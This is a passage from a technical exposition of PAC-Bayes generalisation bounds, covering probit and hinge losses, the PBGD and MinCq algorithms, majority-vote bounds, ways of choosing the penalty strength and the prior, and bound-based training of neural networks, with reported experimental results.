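This mean is the margin of w on the example. The drawn classifier is wrong when y(v·x) is negative, which happens with probability Φ(a), the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds a. The expected zero-one loss is therefore a smooth function of w, called the probit loss. It is ½ for an example on the decision boundary, and approaches 0 as the example moves further onto the correct side or 1 as it moves further onto the wrong side.

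With unit variances the KL term is ½‖w − wp‖². Minimising Catoni's bound for a fixed λ then means minimising

C × (the sum of Φ(aᵢ) over the training examples) + ½‖w − wp‖², with C = λ/n.

The support vector machine (SVM), one of the most widely used classifiers when the paper appeared, minimises

C × (the sum of max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + ½‖w‖².

The penalties are identical if wp = 0. The losses differ, and so does each example's influence on the weights. Setting the gradient of the PAC-Bayes objective to zero gives

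w = wp + C × (the sum of p(aᵢ) yᵢxᵢ/‖xᵢ‖),

where p is the standard Gaussian density. Each example adds a multiple of its own input vector to w, and p(aᵢ) determines how much. The SVM solution is a similar sum, in which every example with a margin below 1 has full influence and every example above 1 has none. For inputs of length 1:

| Margin | Probit loss | Influence, p(a) | Hinge loss (SVM) | Influence |
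|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.999 | 0.004 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.841 | 0.242 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.399 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 0 | 0 |

An example far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, perhaps because someone mislabelled it, hardly affects the PAC-Bayes solution but has its full effect on the SVM solution. However, the hinge loss is convex, so the SVM objective has no poor local minima, while the PAC-Bayes objective can have several.

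Germain and colleagues call the SVM objective a convex relaxation of theirs. The connection is looser than the exact one between squared loss and ridge regression. At a margin of 1, the hinge loss is already 0 while the probit loss is still 0.16, so one must add 0.16 to the hinge loss to bound the probit loss from above. The SVM also doesn't divide by ‖x‖, which gives inputs with a large norm more weight.

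### From the random classifier to a fixed one

A user normally wants to classify with w itself. As with the clipped loss, this doubles the certificate. If w gets an example wrong, Φ(a) is at least ½, and averaging over examples gives

R(w) ≤ 2R(Q).

The same argument applies to any weighted majority vote, because when the vote is wrong, voters with at least half the total weight must be wrong. The Gaussian case is one example, since the posterior is symmetric about w and the majority of its draws always agree with w.

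### Three algorithms

Germain and colleagues built three algorithms on these formulas and called them PBGD1, PBGD2 and PBGD3, after PAC-Bayes gradient descent.

PBGD1 sets wp = 0 and minimises the kl bound on all the training data. It does not require choosing C, because the bound fixes the trade-off between the loss and the penalty.

PBGD2 uses half of the data to find a better prior mean, wp. It minimises the probit objective on that half for seven values of C, from 1 to a million, and each solution becomes a candidate for wp. It then minimises the kl bound on the other half, starting from each candidate, with δ/7 in place of δ to account for the choice among seven priors. This correction adds only ln 7 ≈ 1.9 to the KL term.

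PBGD3 goes back to wp = 0 and the probit objective, and chooses C by tenfold cross-validation, as SVM users do. Because the objective can have several local minima, PBGD3 runs gradient descent from 10 random starting points for each C, or from 100 if C is above 10. The kl bound seemed in practice to have only one minimum, so a single run was enough to minimise it.

### Results

The experiments used 19 two-class problems with 104 to 4,062 training examples each. Four were pairs of MNIST digits and the rest came from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. In one series the features were decision stumps, rules that compare a single input with a threshold. The baseline was AdaBoost, which builds a weighted vote of such rules by repeatedly adding one that does well on the examples the current vote classifies poorly.

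To compute a bound for AdaBoost, Germain and colleagues kept the direction of its weight vector w and searched for the length that gave the lowest kl bound. They could do this because the bound holds for all posteriors at once and rescaling w does not change AdaBoost's predictions. They did the same for PBGD3. Each cell below gives the test error of the fixed classifier, then the bound for the random one.

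| Data set | AdaBoost | PBGD1 | PBGD2 | PBGD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 or 8 | 0.008 / 0.528 | 0.015 / 0.191 | 0.011 / 0.062 | 0.006 / 0.262 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.357 / 0.483 | 0.294 / 0.462 | 0.207 / 0.302 | 0.207 / 0.474 |
| Sonar | 0.231 / 0.644 | 0.269 / 0.579 | 0.173 / 0.547 | 0.125 / 0.622 |
| Adult | 0.149 / 0.394 | 0.168 / 0.270 | 0.169 / 0.209 | 0.159 / 0.364 |
| Mushroom | 0.000 / 0.200 | 0.046 / 0.130 | 0.016 / 0.030 | 0.002 / 0.150 |

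On the digits 0 and 8, the two algorithms with the lowest bounds have the highest test errors. AdaBoost's error rate is below 1%, but its bound is 0.528, little better than the bound of about 0.58 for a weight vector of length zero, which amounts to guessing. The bound is high because a short weight vector in AdaBoost's direction makes predictions too random, and a long one has a large KL. PBGD2's bound of 0.062 must be doubled to cover the fixed classifier, which gives 0.124, about eleven times that classifier's test error. On the small Sonar data set, all four bounds exceed ½, so the doubled bounds exceed 1 and are vacuous.

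PBGD2's bound is lower than AdaBoost's on all 19 data sets, but its test error is lower on nine, higher on nine and equal on one. Comparing the bounds therefore gives almost no indication of which of the two predicts better.

Germain and colleagues compared 95% confidence limits for the test errors and found significant differences on only four of the 19 data sets. PBGD2 and PBGD3 beat AdaBoost on Tic-tac-toe, AdaBoost beat PBGD1 and PBGD2 on Adult and Mushroom, and PBGD3 beat PBGD1 on MNIST 1 or 8. PBGD1 did significantly worse than at least one other algorithm on all four data sets, while PBGD3 never did.

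A second series of experiments replaced the stumps with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs and lets a linear method produce curved boundaries. This series compared the PBGD algorithms with the SVM, and the pattern was similar. On 0 or 8, the SVM had a test error of 0.003 and a bound of 0.257, while PBGD2 had a test error of 0.007 and a bound of 0.058. The SVM significantly beat PBGD1 on three data sets and PBGD2 on two. No algorithm significantly beat the SVM or PBGD3 on any data set. PBGD3, the most accurate of the three PBGD algorithms, takes the form of its objective from PAC-Bayes and the value of C from cross-validation.

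### Learning the covariance as well

The PBGD algorithms learn only the mean of the posterior. In the same year, Crammer, Mohri and Pereira (2009), in *Gaussian Margin Machines*, proposed a rule that also learns a full covariance matrix S. It looks for the Gaussian closest in KL to a fixed one centred on zero, subject to the condition that a weight vector drawn from it classifies each training example correctly with probability at least η. For a single example this condition is

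y(w·x) ≥ z√(xᵀSx),

where z is the number that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability η. For η = 0.977, the mean prediction must be at least two standard deviations on the correct side. As in the SVM, examples may violate the condition at a cost. A change of variables, to the square root of S, makes the problem convex.

The inverse of the optimal covariance is a multiple of the identity plus a weighted sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. The inverse covariance of the Gibbs posterior in ridge regression has the same form, but with equal weights for all examples. Here, examples that satisfy the condition with strict inequality have weight zero. The mean and covariance also depend on each other, unlike in ridge regression.

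Crammer and colleagues tested the method on all 45 pairs of digits in the USPS handwriting dataset, with 100 training examples per pair and images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Over ten repetitions, its mean test error was lower than the SVM's on 36 pairs, and its error varied less on 28 pairs. They chose the settings of both methods using all the remaining training images as a validation set, which was far larger than the set used for training.

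The best η depended on the prediction method. The Gibbs predictor did best with η near 1, and the mean weight vector with η = 0.54, where the condition allows almost half of the draws to misclassify a training example. At that setting, the first term of the risk bound alone is about 0.79, so the bound is too loose to be useful for the most accurate fixed classifier.

### When the Gibbs error misleads

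In an extreme case from the kernel experiments with PBGD3, where the task was to tell the letter A from B, the fixed classifier had a test error of 0.001 and the Gibbs predictor had one of 0.408. The bound on the Gibbs risk was 0.485, and doubling it to bound the fixed classifier's risk gives 0.97.

This can happen because the factor of 2 is a worst case. Suppose three voters are each wrong on a different third of the inputs. On every input, the two correct voters outvote the third, so the vote is always right. The Gibbs error is 1/3, so the bound on the vote's error is 2/3. If slightly less than half of the voters are wrong on every input, the vote is still always right, but the Gibbs error is close to ½ and the bound is close to 1.

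Many practical votes combine weak voters such as stumps, whose individual errors are often not far below ½. The Gibbs error then stays high whatever the weights. A learner that minimises this error will put most of the weight on the few best voters and lose the benefit of voting, which comes from errors cancelling out.

### Ridge regression from a discrete prior

Later in 2009, *From PAC-Bayes Bounds to KL Regularization*, by Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, replaced the Gibbs error with a loss that bounds the error of the vote. It arrived at ridge regression without using Gaussians.

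The set of voters consists of N classifiers h₁, …, h_N, which output +1 or −1, and their opposites −h₁, …, −h_N. The prior is uniform over these 2N voters. The posterior must be "quasi uniform", meaning that each voter and its opposite together have probability 1/N, so the learner can only move probability within a pair. Let wᵢ be the probability of hᵢ minus that of −hᵢ. It lies between −1/N and 1/N, and the vote is the sign of the sum of wᵢhᵢ(x). Since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change this sign, the restriction excludes no linear classifier built from these voters.

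Write m for the margin of the vote, y times the sum of wᵢhᵢ(x). One of their losses is quadratic, (m/γ − 1)² for a chosen γ > 0, and another is exponential, e^(−m/γ). Both are at least 1 whenever the vote is wrong. To bound them, Germain and colleagues expand the loss in powers of m. The square of an average over voters is the average, over pairs of independently drawn voters, of the product of their answers, and that product is itself +1 or −1. The loss is therefore a rescaled Gibbs error for a larger collection of voters, to which Catoni's bound applies. The resulting objective is

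C × (the sum of the losses) + KL(Q‖P).

Both parts are convex in Q, so there are no poor local minima.

To see how the KL behaves, let tᵢ = Nwᵢ, which lies between −1 and 1. The KL is then the average over the N pairs of

k(t) = ½[(1 + t) ln(1 + t) + (1 − t) ln(1 − t)].

The step to ridge regression is the inequality k(t) ≤ t², which gives

KL(Q‖P) ≤ N‖w‖².

The inequality is fairly loose. For t = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, k(t) is 0.005, 0.131 and 0.693, while t² is 0.01, 0.25 and 1.

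Now replace the KL by N‖w‖², use the quadratic loss, and let u = w/γ. Because y is +1 or −1, (y u·h(x) − 1)² equals (y − u·h(x))², the ordinary squared error. If one also drops the limits on the weights, the objective is that of ridge regression with a reference point of zero and

α = Nγ²/C.

With the exponential loss, the same steps give a form of boosting with a squared-norm penalty. The weaker inequality KL(Q‖P) ≤ |w₁| + … + |w_N| gives a penalty on the absolute values of the weights instead.

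This derivation supports ridge regression less firmly than the Gaussian one, where the KL equals the squared distance. Here the squared norm is only an upper bound on the KL, and ridge weights outside the limits correspond to no posterior of the required kind, so the PAC-Bayes bound does not cover them. Scaling the weights down to fit within the limits leaves the vote unchanged but pushes the quadratic loss towards 1.

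The algorithm of Germain and colleagues keeps the exact KL and updates one pair of voters at a time. It adds d/2 to the probability of hᵢ and subtracts d/2 from that of its opposite, so that wᵢ changes by d. For the quadratic loss, the best d solves

(2C/γ²) [ nd + the sum over examples of (m − γ) y hᵢ(x) ] + ½ ln[ (Q(hᵢ) + d/2) / (Q(−hᵢ) − d/2) ] = 0.

The left side increases with d, and the logarithm runs from minus infinity to plus infinity over the allowed range, so there is exactly one solution. The algorithm then updates the margins and moves to the next pair, passing through the pairs in random order until the weights stop changing. Each step takes time proportional to n.

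Suppose N = 10, n = 100, γ = 0.1 and C = 0.01, all weights start at zero, and a voter classifies 60 examples correctly. Without a penalty, the step sets that voter's weight to 0.0200. With the KL penalty the weight is 0.0190, and with the ridge penalty (α = 10) it is 0.0182.

The experiments compared this algorithm with AdaBoost and ridge regression on 20 data sets, using decision stumps as voters and cross-validation to set C and γ. Differences were significant on four of them, with these test errors:

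| Data set | AdaBoost | Ridge | KL, exponential loss | KL, quadratic loss | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 or 8 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.015 | Exponential beats ridge and quadratic |
| MNIST 1 or 8 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.031 | Exponential beats quadratic |
| MNIST 2 or 3 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.029 | Quadratic beats AdaBoost |
| Ringnorm | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.039 | Exponential beats all others |

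A version of the new algorithm wins in all four cases, although on MNIST 1 or 8 it beats only the other version. Ridge regression and the quadratic version use the same loss, so comparing them is the way to judge the KL penalty against the squared norm. The quadratic version has lower test error on 12 data sets and higher test error on seven, but none of these differences is significant. The exponential loss may therefore explain the clear wins over ridge regression just as well as the KL penalty does.

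Choosing C and γ by the bound gave larger test errors than choosing them by cross-validation. Cross-validation usually selected a very small γ, and the bound contains a factor of roughly 1/γ². With γ = 0.01 and 500 examples, the bound for the quadratic loss is above 1,500 even if the KL is zero.

### Counting disagreement: MinCq

The margin also leads to a better bound on the vote than twice the Gibbs error. The Gibbs error is (1 − the mean of m)/2. Let D be the probability that two voters drawn independently from Q disagree, which equals (1 − the mean of m²)/2. The vote is wrong when m is zero or negative, and a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits how often that can happen, given the mean and variance of m. If R(Q) is below ½, the result is

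R(vote) ≤ 1 − (1 − 2R(Q))² / (1 − 2D).

This is known as the C-bound. It falls when the voters improve and also when they disagree more at the same average quality. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, use a simpler relative, four times the probability that two independently drawn voters are both wrong. In three artificial cases, these bounds are:

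| Voters | True error of the vote | Twice the Gibbs error | C-bound | Four times the joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, wrong on different thirds | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Very many, independent, each with error 0.4 | about 0 | 0.80 | about 0 | 0.64 |
| Identical, with error 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The C-bound is at most twice the Gibbs error exactly when D is at least R(Q).

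*Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* turns the C-bound into a learning algorithm called MinCq. Directly minimising the bound's value on the training set leads to overfitting. It also tends to drive both the mean margin and the mean squared margin towards zero, which makes their ratio unstable. MinCq therefore fixes the mean margin at a chosen value μ and minimises the mean squared margin over quasi-uniform posteriors. This is a quadratic program, for which efficient solvers exist.

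For quasi-uniform posteriors, the bounds behind MinCq have no KL term. The gap between training and true error, as measured by the function kl, is the same for a voter and its opposite, so moving probability between them leaves the average gap unchanged. Omitting the term tightens the bounds only slightly, because the KL of such a posterior is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

MinCq is also closely related to ridge regression. Without the limits on the weights, minimising the mean squared margin at a fixed mean margin gives weights proportional to the least-squares fit to the labels, provided that fit is unique. Ridge regression regularises this fit by penalising the squared norm of the weights, while MinCq keeps every weight between −1/N and 1/N.

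On the 45 pairs of MNIST digits, with 500 training examples each, MinCq did better than both AdaBoost with stumps and the SVM with RBF kernels, and both differences were significant in a sign test across the pairs. There was no significant difference on a varied set of UCI problems or on four sets of Amazon reviews. The bounds in these experiments were close to 1. Cross-validation chose a μ of about 0.0001, but with 500 examples the bound allows for an error of about 0.17 in the mean margin, so it cannot show that the true mean is positive. With 100 decision trees as voters on the Mushroom data, larger values of μ were possible and the best bounds fell below 0.2.

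Masegosa and colleagues object that quasi-uniform posteriors can't reduce the probability of a pair in which both voters are poor. This keeps the Gibbs error high, but the learner can still cancel such a pair's effect on the vote by giving its two members equal weight. A more serious limitation is that voters have opposites only when there are two classes. The bound from Masegosa and colleagues works with any number of classes and is easier to minimise. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) later minimised a PAC-Bayes version of the C-bound directly.

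Their experiments with random forests of 100 trees show that the tightest bound can be a poor training objective. With equal weights on all trees, the bound based on twice the Gibbs error was the tightest on most of the 16 data sets. But when they chose the weights by minimising that bound, nearly all the weight went to a few trees and the test error rose on every data set. Minimising the joint-error bound spread the weight over many trees and typically did not raise the test error.

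A more recent approach avoids these substitutes by placing the prior and posterior on whole weight vectors, so that each draw is a complete vote. The PBGD algorithms already did this with Gaussians. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) uses Dirichlet distributions, whose draws are non-negative weights that add up to 1. Its bounds also cover a single vote drawn once and kept, which removes the factor of 2. In its experiments, all the methods had similar test errors, but the bounds on whole votes were much lower than those based on the Gibbs error or the joint error, both of which were vacuous on one data set. The bound for a single fixed vote was only slightly looser than the bound for an average over random votes.

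## Setting the prior and the strength of the penalty

With Gaussian distributions, the designer chooses λ, the prior's variance σ² and its centre w0. The ridge coefficient is then α = n/(2λσ²). Because σ² and w0 define the prior, they must not depend on the data used in the bound. Only some bounds allow λ to depend on those data.

### What it costs to tune λ

The linear bound and Catoni's bound hold for a single λ fixed in advance. To try G values of λ, the learner can again divide δ equally among them, which has the same effect on the bound as adding ln G to the KL.

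Alquier compares the grid 1, 2, …, n, which adds ln n to the complexity term, with the powers of e up to n, which add only about ln ln n. The table uses the earlier example with n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, an empirical risk of 0.05 and a KL of 20.

| Grid for λ | Number of values | Cost, ln G | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best λ picked after seeing the data, not valid) | – | 0 | 0.157 |
| 1, 2, …, 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.172 |
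| Powers of 1.1 | 73 | 4.3 | 0.167 |
| Powers of e | 7 | 1.9 | 0.162 |

The coarsest grid does best because the bound is flat around its minimum. If λ is r times its best value, the terms that depend on it are (r + 1/r)/2 times their minimum. When the best λ lies between two powers of e, using the nearer one makes these terms at most 13% larger. Catoni's bound is smallest at a larger λ in this example. Adding e⁷ ≈ 1,097 to the grid gives a Catoni bound of 0.115, still slightly below the 0.117 from the kl bound.

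The kl bound contains no λ and holds for all posteriors simultaneously. As long as the prior stays fixed, a learner can therefore compute posteriors for any number of λ values, pick one by cross-validation or any other method, and certify it with the same bound, without correcting for the selection.

### How the ridge coefficient grows with n

Write B for KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ). The linear bound adds B/λ + λ/(8n) to the empirical risk, and this sum is smallest at the balancing value given earlier, λ = √(8nB). If the KL stays about the same as the sample grows, the best λ grows like √n. Substituting it into the formula for α gives

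α = √n / (σ²√(32B)),

so the ridge coefficient also grows like √n. With the Bayesian choice λ = n, by contrast, α is 1/(2σ²) for every n. (This is the case of label noise with variance ½, and other noise levels also give a constant α.)

The difference is large in the earlier ridge example, which has ten inputs, σ² = 0.01, a KL of 50 and a loss clipped at 1. The eigenvalues of XᵀX are about n/10. "Shrinkage" is the fraction by which ridge regression reduces the least-squares weights.

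| n | λ from the linear bound | α | Shrinkage | α if λ = n | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,059 | 243 | 20% | 50 | 4.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,590 | 2,428 | 2.4% | 50 | 0.05% |

Shrinkage vanishes in both cases, but much faster with λ = n. The linear bound gives little support for that choice, because its last term is then 1/8 however much data there is.

### Alternating between λ and the posterior

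The linear bound's best λ ignores the training error, apart from its effect on the KL. Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, use the bound described earlier that holds for all λ between 0 and 2n at once. For a given posterior, its best λ is

λ = 2n / ( 1 + √( 1 + 2nR̂(Q) / [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] ) ).

(Their λ equals the λ used here divided by n.) With zero training error, this gives λ = n, the Bayesian value. With a fixed positive training error and a fixed KL divergence, λ grows like √n.

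The posterior Q and λ depend on each other, so Thiemann and colleagues alternate between setting Q to the Gibbs posterior for the current λ and updating λ with the formula. Each step minimises the bound over one while holding the other fixed, so the bound never rises. In the earlier case of 100 examples and two predictors with 10 and 12 errors, starting from the prior gives λ = 63.3. The Gibbs posterior then puts 78% of its weight on the better predictor, which gives λ = 64.6, and further rounds change almost nothing. The bound falls from 0.299 to 0.295.

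The procedure can stop at a local minimum, because the bound is not convex in Q and λ together. Thiemann and colleagues construct an example with n = 200 and δ = 0.25, in which one predictor makes no training errors and about 2.7 million others have a training loss of 0.1. With a uniform prior, the bound has two local minima, both about 0.20. The posterior stays close to the prior at the minimum with the smaller λ, and concentrates on the predictor with no training errors at the other.

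They also prove that there is only one minimum if few predictors are mediocre, meaning clearly worse than the best on the training data, but not far worse. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this condition allows only eight mediocre predictors. In their experiments, the bound was convex in λ even when the condition failed.

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) applies the same alternation to a square-root bound. It rewrites √x as the minimum over λ of x/(2λ) + λ/2, which gives a linear penalty for each fixed λ.

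### Why cross-validation often predicts better

In the 2009 experiments on linear classifiers, the most accurate PAC-Bayes algorithm used cross-validation to set its penalty strength. A bound on the gap between training and true error must hold for every data distribution, so the actual gap on a particular problem may be far smaller. When it is, the bound makes settings with a larger KL look worse than they are.

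Suppose n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. A strong penalty gives a training error of 0.10 and a KL of 5, while a weak penalty gives a training error of 0.02 and a KL of 100. The kl bounds are 0.153 and 0.158 respectively, so minimising the bound selects the strong penalty. But the true errors could easily be 0.11 and 0.03. Cross-validation estimates these errors directly, with a standard error of roughly 0.01 at this sample size, and would almost certainly lead to the weak penalty.

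Alquier points out that a poor choice of λ matters more for a Gibbs posterior than for a method that only minimises training error. With such a method, λ appears only in the analysis, so a poor value loosens the bound but doesn't change the predictor. The Gibbs posterior itself depends on λ, so a value that loosens the bound is also likely to make the predictor perform badly.

The experiments of Thiemann and colleagues fit this explanation, since they were designed to make the bound tight. The researchers trained many small SVMs, each on a few randomly chosen points, and measured each one's error on the remaining points. The bound still holds with these validation errors if n is replaced by the number of remaining points. With a uniform prior over m SVMs, the KL is at most ln m, which is 7.6 for 2,000 SVMs. On eight UCI data sets, a weighted vote of the SVMs, with weights chosen by minimising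 the bound, roughly matched a single SVM tuned by cross-validation and took much less computing time. However, the two methods use different learners, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of λ.

### Colder or warmer than Bayes

Bayesian neural networks often predict better with λ above n than with the Bayesian value λ = n. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect, because n/λ acts as a temperature. In ridge regression, a colder posterior means a smaller α.

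Pitas and Arbel argue that PAC-Bayes bounds make the effect less surprising, because the bounds give λ = n no special role when the sample is finite. They trained networks on three regression data sets and on MNIST, and centred both the prior and the posterior on the trained weights. They then used separate examples to set the posterior's variance for each λ. As λ rose, the test loss and their estimate of the bound both fell until the predictor was practically deterministic. The effect was stronger with wider priors.

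The posterior mean stayed the same, so raising λ only removed noise from weights that already predicted well. This provides little evidence about how strongly to shrink the mean. The estimated bound is also an oracle bound, as noted earlier, and not a certificate.

With noisy labels, the opposite advice can be right. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study the rule that minimises

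n H(R̂(Q)) + k KL(Q‖P),

where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) is the binary entropy, the KL is also in bits, and R̂(Q) may not exceed ½. The minimiser is a Gibbs posterior with λ = (n/k) ln( (1 − R̂(Q))/R̂(Q) ), so a larger k means a smaller λ. At k = 1 the rule is a form of Bayesian inference that estimates the rate of wrong labels from the data.

Suppose a predictor with reasonable prior weight has a true error of 0.1. With k = 1, the rule's error can approach 0.28 in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The good predictor requires about nH(0.1) ≈ 0.47n bits. A predictor with true error L fits all n labels by chance with probability (1 − L)ⁿ, so we can expect one such fit among roughly (1 − L)⁻ⁿ of these predictors. If their prior weights decrease slowly enough, the one that fits requires only about n log₂(1/(1 − L)) bits. This is less than 0.47n whenever L is below 0.28, so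 the rule selects it over the good predictor.

With k = 5, the worst-case limit falls to about 0.12. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error approaches 0.1 or less if k grows with n, but more slowly than n/log n. Their best k is about √( n/(KL + log n) ), where KL is the good posterior's KL divergence from the prior. This corresponds to a λ of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, as in the linear bound.

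Zhu and colleagues consider the worst combination of prior and noisy data, while Pitas and Arbel start from a prior already centred on good weights.

### The width of the prior

The certificate, unlike the ridge weights, depends on σ² even when α is fixed, and it can be very sensitive to the prior's width.

Let the posterior be N(w, σ_Q²I) and the prior N(w0, σ_P²I), with d weights. Setting the derivative of the KL with respect to σ_P² to zero gives the best prior variance,

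σ_P² = σ_Q² + ‖w − w0‖²/d.

The best prior variance depends on the trained weights, so the learner cannot use it directly. A prior variance r times the best one raises the KL by (d/2)(ln r + 1/r − 1). With 1,000 weights, a variance twice the best one adds 97 nats. Choosing from a grid with steps of 10% that covers a factor of a million, about 145 values, adds 5 nats, and rounding to the nearest value adds less than 1 more. A fine grid is worthwhile here, unlike for λ, because the KL added by a wrong variance is proportional to the number of weights.

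*Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (Reeb, Doerr and colleagues, 2018) uses such a grid for regression. A Gaussian process is a Gaussian distribution over functions. Its kernel determines how strongly a function's values at two inputs vary together, and typically has a length scale, which controls how quickly the functions change, and a variance, which controls how large they get. When the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean is the function that kernel ridge regression fits with the assumed noise variance as the ridge coefficient.

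The usual training method picks the kernel settings and the noise variance by maximising the marginal likelihood. Reeb and colleagues minimise the kl bound instead, with a loss of 1 if the prediction misses the label by more than a chosen tolerance and 0 otherwise. The KL between prior and posterior is finite even though both are distributions over whole functions. Given the function's values at the training inputs, the prior and posterior have the same conditional distribution over the rest of the function, so only those values contribute to the KL.

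The kernel settings are part of the prior. Reeb and colleagues optimise them by gradient descent and then round the logarithm of each to one of 1,201 values between −6 and 6. Each setting therefore adds ln 1,201 ≈ 7.1 nats to the bound's complexity term. A length scale and a variance together add 14 nats, while a separate length scale for each of eight inputs, plus the variance, adds 64. The rounding had almost no effect on the predictions, and a coarser grid did not improve the bound much.

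The noise variance appears only in the posterior, so the learner can tune the ridge coefficient on the training data without adding a penalty to the bound, whereas tuning the kernel does add one. Reeb and colleagues report much better certificates than those of other Gaussian process methods, often by a factor of more than two.

### When the predictors depend on the data

A learner can break the rule about priors even if the prior's mean and variance are fixed. Suppose it trains a neural network on all the data, replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights, and puts a Gaussian prior with a fixed mean and variance on the weights of this linear model. The resulting penalty is attractive because it depends on the number of independent directions in the training gradients and only weakly on the total number of weights.

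The resulting bound is invalid. The inputs to the linear model are gradients of the trained network, so they depend on the training labels. A PAC-Bayes prior is a distribution over predictors, and the same Gaussian over weights describes different predictors when these gradients change. The proof therefore cannot average over samples while holding each predictor fixed.

An extreme case shows how badly this can fail. Suppose a classifier has one weight v and predicts the sign of v·f(x), where the feature f(x) equals the label (+1 or −1) for every training input and +1 for every other input. If the prior is N(0, 1) and the posterior is N(3, 1), the KL is 4.5 and the training error is 0.001. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the kl formula gives a bound of 0.016 on the true error, but the true error is one half if the two classes are equally common and inputs never repeat. Building the features from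 separate data would make the bound valid.

### Where to centre the prior

The prior is usually centred at zero. For neural networks, the random initial weights are often a better choice. They are independent of the data, so the bound remains valid, and the penalty depends only on how far training moves the weights. Suppose 10,000 initial weights have mean zero and a variance of 0.01 each, and training moves them a distance of 2 in a direction unrelated to their initial values. The trained weights are then at a squared distance of about 104 from zero but 4 from the starting point.

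Weights pre-trained on another data set can be even closer, and they are a valid centre for the prior as long as that data set does not include the examples used in the bound.

If no such weights are available, the learner can set aside part of its data, train w0 on that part, and compute the bound on the rest. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor used this idea for SVMs in 2006, and Parrado-Hernández and colleagues developed it further in 2012. Dziugaite and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021, and PBGD2 from the previous section also uses it. The posterior may still depend on all the data, because the bound holds for all posteriors at once. Only the empirical risk must be computed on the remaining examples.

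Holding back data to choose the prior's centre makes n smaller in the bound, so it helps only if the KL falls enough. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 50, the penalty in the square-root bound is 0.054. If using half the data to choose the centre reduces the KL to 2, the penalty on the other half is 0.032. But if the original KL is only 5, the penalty without splitting the data is 0.026, and the same split would raise it to 0.028 even if the KL fell to zero.

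### Centring the prior on the expected output

Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, avoid the split by using a centre, w0, that nobody can compute. It is the average weight vector that the algorithm would produce over all possible training sets of size n. It depends on the data distribution but not on the particular sample, so it is a valid centre. The learner only needs to know how far the trained weights are likely to be from w0.

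Tikhonov regularisation limits how far the solution can move when one training example is replaced, a property called stability. If an SVM minimises the sum of the hinge losses plus α‖w‖², and the input vectors have length at most 1, replacing one example changes the slope of the total loss by at most 2. The penalty's slope changes by 2α per unit of distance, so the solution moves by at most 1/α.

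The changes from n independent examples partly cancel, as in a random walk, so the trained weights stay within about √n/α of their average. Rivasplata and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is at most (√n/α)(1 + √(½ ln(1/δ))). With equal-variance Gaussians this gives

KL(Q‖P) ≤ n (1 + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² / (2σ²α²).

The final certificate relies on both this inequality and the PAC-Bayes bound, so it holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With n = 10,000, σ² = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the KL is 247 for α = 100, 42 for α = 243 and 2.5 for α = 1,000. For comparison, a prior centred on zero gives a KL of 50 if the trained weights have length 1. The limit stays constant if α grows like √n, the same rate the linear bound suggested.

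This argument for Tikhonov regularisation differs from the Gaussian calculation. The algorithm still shrinks the weights towards zero, but the PAC-Bayes penalty measures their distance from a different point. Shrinkage keeps that distance small by making the algorithm less sensitive to single examples. The slope of the squared loss grows with the error, so the same argument needs further conditions for that loss, such as bounded inputs and labels.

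Rivasplata and colleagues tested the stability bound on SVMs with 49 combinations of penalty strength and kernel width. It was tighter than the zero-centred bound for almost all combinations with α of at least 1 on a data set with 768 examples, but only for strong penalties and some kernel widths on a data set with 7,200. With weak penalties it became loose, as the formula predicts. On the larger data set, however, choosing the settings by the stability bound gave a test error of about 0.12, much lower than the error from choosing them by the zero-centred bound.

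## Training neural networks on the bound

For a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, neither the Gibbs posterior nor the average loss under a Gaussian has a usable formula. The learner can still minimise a PAC-Bayes bound step by step, estimating the average loss and its gradient by sampling and computing the KL term with the exact formula for Gaussians.

### Sampling the weights

The posterior Q gives each weight j an independent Gaussian distribution with mean wⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ. The prior P has centre w0 and the same variance σ² for every weight. To minimise the linear objective R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ, the learner adjusts every wⱼ and sⱼ by stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each against a gradient estimated on a random batch of examples.

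1. Draw a standard Gaussian number vⱼ for each weight and set uⱼ = wⱼ + sⱼvⱼ.
2. Run the network with the weights u on the batch, and compute the derivative gⱼ of the loss with respect to each uⱼ by backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a network.
3. Use gⱼ as the loss gradient for wⱼ, and gⱼvⱼ as the loss gradient for sⱼ.
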